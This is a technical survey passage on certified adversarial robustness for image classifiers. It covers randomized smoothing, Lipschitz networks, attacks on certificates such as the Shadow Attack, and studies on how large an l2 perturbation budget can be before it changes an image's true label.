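For stickers and malware, the guidance's "almost certainly" is a conjecture about the models people actually build, and it has to be shown by experiment. It may well be true, because a model that changes its answer in response to a faint pattern may be relying on features that an attacker can also exploit with a sticker or a rewritten program.

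One way to test the conjecture is to collect models that withstand a realistic attacker and check whether they also withstand small l2 perturbations. If they all do, the conjecture gains support, and each one that doesn't is a counterexample. But few models withstand a realistic attacker. Undefended models that fail both tests are poor evidence for the conjecture, since they would fail both even if the two weaknesses were unrelated.

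Another way to test this is to find inputs where a small change fools the model and measure how often a realistic attack works on the same inputs. Pierazzi and colleagues did something close to this for Android. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, usually within a few minutes per app. So in this case, working programs could exploit a weakness in the features. However, they did not start from small changes, and they argue that a cap on the size of the feature change matters little to such an attacker. Their result supports the link between editing features and editing programs more than it supports the guidance's claim about small norms.

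### A required property, a required proof and a required first step

Where containment holds, a finished system secure against the strong attacker must also withstand small changes. This doesn't imply that the system needs a certificate for small changes, or that researchers must deal with small changes first, though people often draw these conclusions.

If a weak attacker can fool a model, so can every stronger attacker. But a failed proof of robustness does not show that even the weak attacker can fool the model, because a model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it.

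Treating the certificate as the goal can also lead researchers to choose a model by certified accuracy alone and pass over one that does better under attack. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, in tests with small square patches on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack closely tracked clean accuracy but not certified accuracy. Networks whose units each covered a somewhat larger part of the image did better under attack than in the proofs.

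Without a certificate, nobody can be sure a model is robust, so there is good reason to want proofs for a system that matters. But a proof against the strong attacker would also cover the weak one, so even someone who insists on certificates doesn't have to start with proofs against small changes.

A model that is robust to a strong attack is also robust to any weaker attack the strong one includes, but it does not have to be trained against the weaker attack first. For example, Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and l1 changes of up to 12 (the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), but never against l2 changes. Any change with an l2 norm of up to about 0.22 falls within at least one of these two limits, so a model robust to both is also robust to that change. For a linear classifier, the guarantee extends to just over 0.6, and they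 expected this to hold approximately for networks made of many linear pieces.

The classifier was never trained on l2 changes, but at an l2 budget of 0.5 it kept 66.4% accuracy under attack, nearly matching the 68.7% of the same kind of network trained on them directly.

Where containment fails, it may be even better to defend directly against the realistic attack. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on images partly covered by adversarial rectangles, and it had 90.5% accuracy on 40 stop signs under a sticker attack. Randomized smoothing, the usual way to get an l2 certificate, had 62.5%, and an undefended model had 25%.

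Starting small can still help with training. The same researchers found that adversarial training made no progress when it started at an l-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels. Starting at 4 levels and repeatedly doubling the budget produced a face recogniser with about 36% accuracy at 16 levels, compared with 0% for an undefended one. This supports small changes as a first step for that method and norm, but the finding is empirical and does not follow from containment.

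### Why test small changes first

The practical argument for running the small-change test first is that it takes less work. It reuses existing images and their labels, and a white-box attacker can follow the gradient. Carlini and colleagues say this search usually takes 100 to 1,000 steps for an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, while black-box attacks often take more than 100,000 queries. Testing stickers also requires choosing their shape and position, and a physical trial requires printing them and photographing the sign from different angles. The small-change test also has a stated limit, so other researchers can check a reported failure by measuring the change and running the model once.

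So it makes sense to run the easier test first, especially in a field where so many defences have failed it. If a defence is said to stop an attacker who can make any small change, one failure refutes the claim for that image and makes the harder test unnecessary. If the defence passes, it still needs the harder test.

When it is unclear whether the stronger attacks include the small l2 perturbations, failing the l2 test is a reason to investigate the defence, not to discard it. A road-sign classifier that resists sticker attacks but fails against l2 perturbations of size 0.5 may still be the best one available if attackers cannot edit the camera's pixels.

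## How an l2 certificate is obtained and what it leaves open

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best l2 certificates currently come from randomized smoothing and from Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast their output can change.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, $f$, into a new one, $g$, whose answer is the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value moves by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ:

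$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the strongest one that the vote shares alone can support, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose $f$ gives the leading label to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image whose l2 distance from $x$ is less than

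$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Because 99% of draws fall below 2.326, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$, and by symmetry $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.326$. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is (0.5/2) × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

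Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through $f$ and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. The other labels can share at most what is left, so set $p_B = 1 - p_A$.
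4. If the bound on $p_A$ is above one half, report the label and the radius, which simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

With this many votes, the confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius in the example drops from 1.163 to about 1.145.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224-by-224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 norm of about 194, about 167 times the certified radius. An ordinary classifier does badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

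### Why the guarantee holds

If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote between two labels, A and B, cannot change much.

To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible $f$: the one that gives A at least $p_A$ of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. Such an $f$ should assign B to the points that are much more common in the new cloud than in the old. How much more common a point is depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst $f$ therefore splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and gives B everything beyond it. After the move, A's share of the vote is

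$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Class A keeps its majority as long as its worst-case share exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, that share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0 and to 50% at 1.16.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size and design. In 2019 this made smoothing the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. But the certified radius has to hold for the worst possible $f$, so the smoothed version of the real $f$ may be robust well beyond it. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version gives every input the same label, even though the formula certifies only a tiny radius around one input.

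### The sampling ceiling

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that $p_A$ equals 1. After $n$ unanimous votes, the best lower bound on $p_A$ with error rate α is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a smaller $p_A$ would have produced a unanimous vote with probability less than α. For 100,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.81σ.

With σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.95, so no image can receive a certificate at a radius of 1.0, however robust the model is. This explains the zeros in published tables, such as these results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

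| σ | Ceiling | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The drop from 25% to 0% in the second row is therefore a limit of the proof, not a sign that an attacker with a budget of 1.0 can fool the model. (The ceiling also exposes a slip in the paper. Its summary of ImageNet results credits 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, which is impossible with this many votes. The appendix has the correct value, σ = 1.0.)

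More votes increase the largest certifiable radius very slowly. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. More noise increases the radius faster but lowers clean accuracy, from 83% to 47% in the table.

Collecting the votes for a certificate is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time, and they certified only 500 photographs. Classifying an image without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

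### Removing the noise first

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy, and someone who already has a good classifier may not want to train another. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a second model that removes the noise from each copy before the copy reaches the classifier. The certificate stays valid because the theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be the denoiser and classifier combined.

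The early denoisers were not very good. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. Such a model works at many noise levels, so they calculated which level matches σ and ran it there. Generating a picture normally takes hundreds of small denoising steps, but they got better accuracy from a single step. Their explanation is that over repeated steps the denoiser fills in missing detail, and so does part of the classification itself.

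They trained nothing new for ImageNet. In the table, clean accuracy is in brackets:

| l2 budget | Smoothing, 2019 | Diffusion denoising, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At a radius of 0.5, the previous best was 57%. The gain nearly disappears at 3.0, where a method that trains classifiers for noise had already reached 23.4%. Some of this drop is probably due to sampling, since the 2022 experiments used only 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. With that many copies, at σ = 1.0 and 99.9% confidence, an image can be certified at 3.0 only if at most three of the 10,000 votes (0.03%) are for other classes. With 100,000 votes, the limit would be about 100 (0.1%).

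The classifier used in these experiments scores 88.6% on ImageNet by itself. Smoothing therefore reduced clean accuracy by about 6 percentage points at the smallest budget and nearly 29 at the largest.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The main alternative to voting is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Kr$. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score $f(x)$, and an image scores 0.6. If $K = 1$, an attacker needs an l2 change of at least 0.6 to bring the score to zero, so the certified radius is 0.6. In general, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$. With more than two labels, it is the smallest radius found by comparing the leading label with each of the others.

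This certificate is deterministic, so it does not depend on random sampling, and Brau and colleagues point out that it needs only a single pass through the network. The hard part is finding a good value for $K$. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper bound, but the errors multiply too. If the bound for each of 32 layers is 10% too high, the total is about 21 times too high and the certified radius about 21 times too small.

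Researchers avoid this by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve l2 distances, giving each layer a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. But this restriction makes networks harder to train and rules out many standard components, including transformer attention layers, which have no simple Lipschitz bound. For years these networks stayed small and did poorly on ImageNet.

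*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Its training method adjusts the matrices while keeping them orthogonal. It replaces convolutions, the usual way for a network to combine neighbouring pixels, with horizontal and vertical shifts. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances exactly only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

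Their largest network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025, reached 40.7% with extra, generated training images. A separately trained version of the 2026 network reaches 22.4% at a budget of 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier design, but has a clean accuracy of only 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, with generated images added to the training set, the network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

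These are the best deterministic results, but smoothing still certifies much more. On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, the 2019 method certified 37% and the 2022 method 54.3%. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method certified 65.5% at a budget of 0.5, while the 2026 network certified 55.8% at the smaller budget of 0.42. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the 2022 classifiers were trained on larger image datasets.

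Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong and takes thousands of passes through the network. The error rate seems a weak objection. For a unanimous vote, the number of noisy copies needed to certify a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies. The number of passes is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to check each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for this and Lipschitz networks ideal.

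Lipschitz networks may still have room to improve. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof by their co-author Klas Leino that if images with different labels are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and exactly certifiable by its Lipschitz constant. The proof does not show that training will find this function, and approximating it may take a much larger network. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues found that quadrupling the width of their network raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

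### Why the norm is usually l2

The mathematics of both methods suits l2. Gaussian noise is spread equally in every direction, so the effect of shifting it depends only on the straight-line, or l2, distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that, knowing only the vote shares, one can certify exactly the changes within an l2 distance of $R$. Orthogonal matrices preserve l2 length but generally don't preserve length in other norms.

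Attack research has more often used l-infinity, which Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, call the most standard threat model. They asked whether another kind of noise could certify l-infinity robustness as Gaussian noise does l2 robustness. They proved that for any lp norm with $p$ above 2, the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to $d^{1-2/p}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For l-infinity, the standard deviation must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

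Dividing the l2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ still gives an l-infinity certificate, and Blum and colleagues show that smoothing can hardly do better. On a 224-by-224 colour image, the example radius of 1.16 becomes 0.003, less than one brightness level. Certifying the common l-infinity budget of 8/255 would take an l2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, so the typical noise on each pixel would be more than three times the range from black to white.

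Going from 32-by-32 to 224-by-224 images multiplies the required standard deviation of the noise by 7, but averaging each 7-by-7 block of pixels reduces the noise by the same factor, so resolution alone is less of an obstacle than it appears. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of averaging to show that doubling an image's resolution can double its certified l2 radius. But an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is already demanding on small images. It requires an l2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, where the 2019 method certified only 14% of images at 1.5.

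The result of Blum and colleagues applies to every kind of noise, but only to guarantees that hold for any base classifier. Methods that examine the network itself can certify l-infinity budgets directly. One of them, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each unit could take as the input varies. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this method has difficulties with large networks because it takes a great deal of time and memory, and the ranges have to pass through every layer.

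So researchers certify l2 robustness largely because they can prove more for l2 than for other norms. This is a sensible way to choose a research problem, but it gives a defender no reason to expect attackers to keep their changes small in l2, so it does not provide the justification called for in the 2019 guidance.

### Certificates for manipulated images

A certificate describes the image that the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this with a method they call the Shadow Attack. They penalised roughness, shifts in overall colour, and differences between the changes to the red, green and blue channels, because people would notice these, but they did not cap the l2 norm of the change. The resulting changes look like soft shading and have an l2 norm well above the usual limits.

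The attack also has to make a wrong label win the vote over noisy copies of the image. At each of 300 steps, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies and moved the image towards a region where nearly all the copies get the same wrong label. They report success on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. In one example, a lightly shaded photograph of a black swan gets the label "hook" with a large certified radius.

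| Images | σ | Mean radius, natural | Mean radius, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the manipulated images have larger radii on average, which is true on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it is true only at the lowest noise level, where the difference is tiny. A defender who treated a large radius as a sign that an image is genuine would do worse than chance on CIFAR-10.

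Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not contradict any theorem, despite the paper's title. If the shaded swan has a certificate of radius 0.3 for "hook", every image within 0.3 of it also gets the label "hook". The original photograph is more than 0.3 away, so the certificate does not cover the attacker's change.

Cullen and colleagues make this criticism more general in a 2025 position paper. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the model labels differently, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the model is already wrong, the different label may be the right one. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with a constant vote share of 75%, so that every input gets a certificate but the certificates are useless. They conclude that certificates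 may provide "more security theater than actual security", particularly for users who take the word "guarantee" at face value.

They accept in principle the reply that some protection is better than none, but they expect people who believe a model's robustness is guaranteed to neglect other defences. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no study of users to support it.

Certificates can help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses the certified radius at each step. While the label is still correct, the attacker must move farther than the radius to have any chance of changing it. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can move back towards the original image by up to the new image's certified radius, and the label will stay wrong. The median change was more than 10% smaller than with other attacks, although the attack succeeded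 less often on ImageNet.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping certificates and vote shares secret. That could hinder an outsider, but a white-box attacker can run the certification procedure themselves. The attack does not violate the guarantee, since every adversarial example it finds lies outside the certified radius of the original image.

### What certified accuracy guarantees

A classifier that gives every input the same label has a certificate for every image, but its certified accuracy is low. Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem about certified accuracy that applies to every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented.

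Let $D$ be the distribution from which unaltered images come, and let $D'$ be what the model receives after an attacker has moved each image by at most ε in the chosen norm. Writing $\mathrm{CA}_\varepsilon$ for certified accuracy at that budget, the theorem is

$$\mathrm{CA}_\varepsilon(f, D) \ \le\ \mathrm{Acc}(f, D') \quad \text{for every such } D'$$

The proof is short. If an image counts towards certified accuracy, the model labels it correctly and gives the same label to everything within ε. The attacker's version is within ε, so its label stays the same. If the true label has not changed either, the model is still right. Images without a certificate may go either way, and can only add to the accuracy. (Mangal and colleagues print the result with a strict inequality, but their proof allows the two sides to be equal, as they are for a perfect model with a certificate everywhere.)

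The theorem applies to a whole distribution, while researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample of images. Mangal and colleagues use standard statistics to estimate the first from the second. The 2022 figure of 71.1% comes from 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, certified accuracy on new photographs of the same kind is at least about 67%, with 95% confidence. The original objection that certificates cover only the images someone has checked is therefore much weaker, provided that new images come from the same source as the tested ones. The estimate would not apply to photographs taken in fog, for example, if the test set had none.

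The theorem also assumes that the certification method never wrongly certifies an image. Lipschitz certificates meet this condition, but smoothing meets it only approximately. Allowing for smoothing's 0.1% error rate on 500 images lowers the 2019 figure of 49% only slightly, to about 48%.

The certificate describes the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system uses perhaps 100. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can make the vote nearly even, so the system usually abstains. Wrong answers are still rare, but the abstentions may be enough for an attacker who wants to disable the system.

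Mangal and colleagues also prove that when a system certifies each input as it arrives, an input that passes the check "is not an adversarial example". This second theorem assumes that the attacker stays within ε of the original input, and in it an adversarial example is an input whose label differs from the original's. The theorem is therefore consistent with Cullen and colleagues' claim that a certificate provides no information about whether an input has been attacked. The shaded swan lies outside ε, so it can pass the check without contradicting the theorem.

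Another assumption is that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that moving any image by ε or less leaves its true label unchanged. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets are separated in this way at the usual values of ε. But Cullen and colleagues note that a certified radius of, say, 2 means little unless we know how far apart the images are. If a change within the certified radius turns one kind of object into another, a model certified to keep the same answer will be wrong on at least one of the two images.

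## How large the budget may be before robustness becomes an error

The containment proof and the theorem about certified accuracy both assume that no permitted change alters an image's true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this assumption fails at some published budgets, and that a model can then be wrong because it is robust.

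### The smallest change that alters the true label

Most adversarial examples exploit a model that is too sensitive and changes its answer even though the image's true label stays the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the attacker changes the image enough to change its true label, but the model still gives its original answer. For example, someone redraws part of a handwritten 3 so that it becomes a 5, and the model still reads it as a 3.

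For an image $x$ with true label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest such change as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ gives the true label, in practice the label people give the image, and $\bot$ stands for images people cannot label. A change that only makes the image unrecognizable therefore doesn't count.

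Suppose a model classifies $x$ correctly and is certified at $x$ for a budget ε. If ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model must misclassify some image within the budget. If ε is smaller, the certificate forces no such error, but the model's prediction may still change under perturbations larger than ε that preserve the true label.

An l2 budget large enough to cover harmless changes to an image can also cover changes to its true class. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compared distances between MNIST handwritten digits. Apart from the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest two digits with different labels are a 4 and a 9, at an l2 distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8, but it is still plainly a 4. A budget below 2.83 would not cover the noisy 4, while a budget of 4.8 would require the model to classify that 9 as a 4.

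The budget has to be even smaller. If the 4 and the 9 both had certificates with a radius above 1.41, the two certified regions would overlap, and the model would have to give the images in the overlap two labels at once. The volume conversion in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* gives an l2 budget of 1.58 for these digits, which is too large for this pair, although one such pair reduces the number of images a model can certify by at most one.

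Goodfellow concluded that it was "mostly L2 that I intend to discourage". He preferred l-infinity for images because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole budget on a few pixels, which could erase or draw a stroke. He wanted the budget to be as large as possible while the label stayed the same, so that researchers could test a model on more of the possible images. He rejected the common idea that the budget should be small enough to make changes invisible.

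Choosing a better measure of distance is a hard way to solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one could classify any new image perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and finding the nearest. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could define the distance between two images as 0 if their labels match and 1 if they don't.

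The l2 distance cannot be aligned with human judgement for photographs. It takes one line of code to compute, so if it were aligned, image recognition would have been easy. A certificate requires a much weaker condition, that the label stays the same within ε of the images in question, and l2 can satisfy this if ε is small enough.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based examples from MNIST to test whether existing defences had become too robust. For each digit, they took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, slanted and resized them to find a close match. They moved the original towards that match as far as an l-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4 allowed. MNIST pixel values run from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), so a budget of 0.4 lets a full-ink pixel fade to 0.6 and a blank one darken to 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by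 hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the automated examples and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the automated examples succeeded 37% of the time and the handmade ones 88%. Another automated attack, which altered only about 25 of the 784 pixels but could change each by any amount, succeeded on 55%.

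One defence from 2019 had a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and people's answers had changed on many of these examples.

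On the examples at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The sample is small because few examples at 0.3 changed people's minds, but the pattern also held across a series of networks, which agreed with people less often as the training budget increased.

Tramèr and colleagues report that even models robust only to l-infinity changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on these examples. This is a bigger problem for the case for small budgets than the argument from $\varepsilon^*$, because a model can be robust at 0.1 without ignoring a change of 0.3. Training against small changes seems to have made models ignore larger ones anyway, at least on digits. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, still leaves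 open whether robustness to small changes helps against them.

Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, so a model can use shortcuts that work only on such tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it survives l-infinity changes of 0.4, but people do not recognise an 8 that way. A model can therefore withstand every change within its budget because it relies on an unsuitable feature, which complicates Mangal and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples expose such reliance.

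Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of adversarial example when training includes both at once rather than one after the other. Some of the conflict may therefore come from the training method, but for budgets above $\varepsilon^*$ it is logically unavoidable with any method.

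### How small is small enough

These experiments provide little direct evidence about small l2 budgets. They used other norms and a dataset of digit images, which are much simpler than photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose this dataset because it was the only one on which anyone could train models to withstand large changes. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.4 produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of 11.2.

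In two edited ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an l2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise of the same norm is practically invisible, so l2 is a poor measure of how much an edit changes what a picture shows. But 19 is 38 times the usual budget of 0.5, and more than six times the largest budget, 3.0, at which smoothing has certified a useful share of ImageNet. Requiring robustness to l2 changes is compatible with these examples only because the budgets are small.

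An edit like this gives only an upper bound on $\varepsilon^*$, because a better-chosen edit might be smaller. Distances between images in a dataset are also upper bounds. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest MNIST digits with different labels were 0.76 apart in l-infinity, but people relabelled some digits after changes of 0.3. A large distance between a dataset's classes is therefore weak evidence that a budget is safe, and researchers have to ask people to label the altered images.

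Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, did this with 399 participants. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a model, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
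|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |

The other 43% of answers do not necessarily reflect a new true label. Participants' average confidence in that group fell from 4.31 to 2.97 out of 5, so many of the pictures had probably just become unclear, whereas people were confidently wrong about the digits. An l2 norm of 6 is 12 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

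*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained models to change ImageNet photographs. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and sorted it into one of nine categories. At an l2 distance of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture's category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

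Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 30 is far less than it takes to swap one picture for another. Changes designed with an ordinary model hardly affected people at all, which may be why human vision had seemed so stable. With the best model as a guide, Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers begin to shift towards the chosen category at a distance of about 9. (This estimate is rough, since the same list gives another model a score far beyond the range of distances they tested.)

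The evidence closest to commonly used budgets comes from CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a record at the time. They examined the 2,629 attacked test images it misclassified and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. A change within this budget has an l2 norm of at most 1.74, about three and a half times the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

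In 39% of those 727 images, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the classifier. The standard benchmark counts these as the classifier's mistakes even though people's answers changed too, so a perfect score would require the classifier to disagree with most of the raters. Most of the other images had become ambiguous, which would not count as a label change under the definition of $\varepsilon^*$.

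Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, and they predict that ever-larger models will level off at the same accuracy. The human estimate assumes that people would get all the other 7,371 images right, and only three people took part, all from the research team. These participants also misclassified some of the unaltered images, but their accuracy fell by at least 21% on the attacked versions, so difficult photographs cannot explain the whole result.

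People can notice a perturbation long before it changes what they recognise in the picture. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people rarely spotted attacks at small budgets but readily spotted them at 8/255. Such trials help researchers judge whether an attack would go undetected, but not whether it has changed the right answer.

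With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly across a CIFAR-10 image can change each value by only about two brightness levels. None of these studies gives a reason to think that people would relabel more than a few images after a change of that size. The requirement is therefore sound at this budget for ordinary photographs, although nobody has proved a lower limit on $\varepsilon^*$.

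The evidence undermines the plan of certifying a small budget first and then steadily enlarging it. On CIFAR-10, the label changes found by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that a perfect robustness score at an l2 budget of 1.74 would mean wrong answers on perhaps 3% of images. The 2019 smoothing results already include certificates at 1.5, not far below that budget. ImageNet seems to leave more room, but a large enough budget would also cover changes that people rightly treat as changes of content.

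The limit also depends on the task. Suppose a model has to read a distant traffic light that covers two by two pixels. Turning those four pixels from pure red to pure green is an l2 change of 2.83, whatever the size of the photograph. A certificate with a radius of 3.0 would force the model to give the same answer for both colours. A budget of 0.5 is too small to turn even one pixel green.

A sensible budget would therefore vary from image to image. Sharif and colleagues consider this, but point out that it would require either an automatic way to set each threshold or a person to check every image. Finding $\varepsilon^*(x)$ exactly requires knowing the true labels of the images around $x$, which the classifier is supposed to predict.

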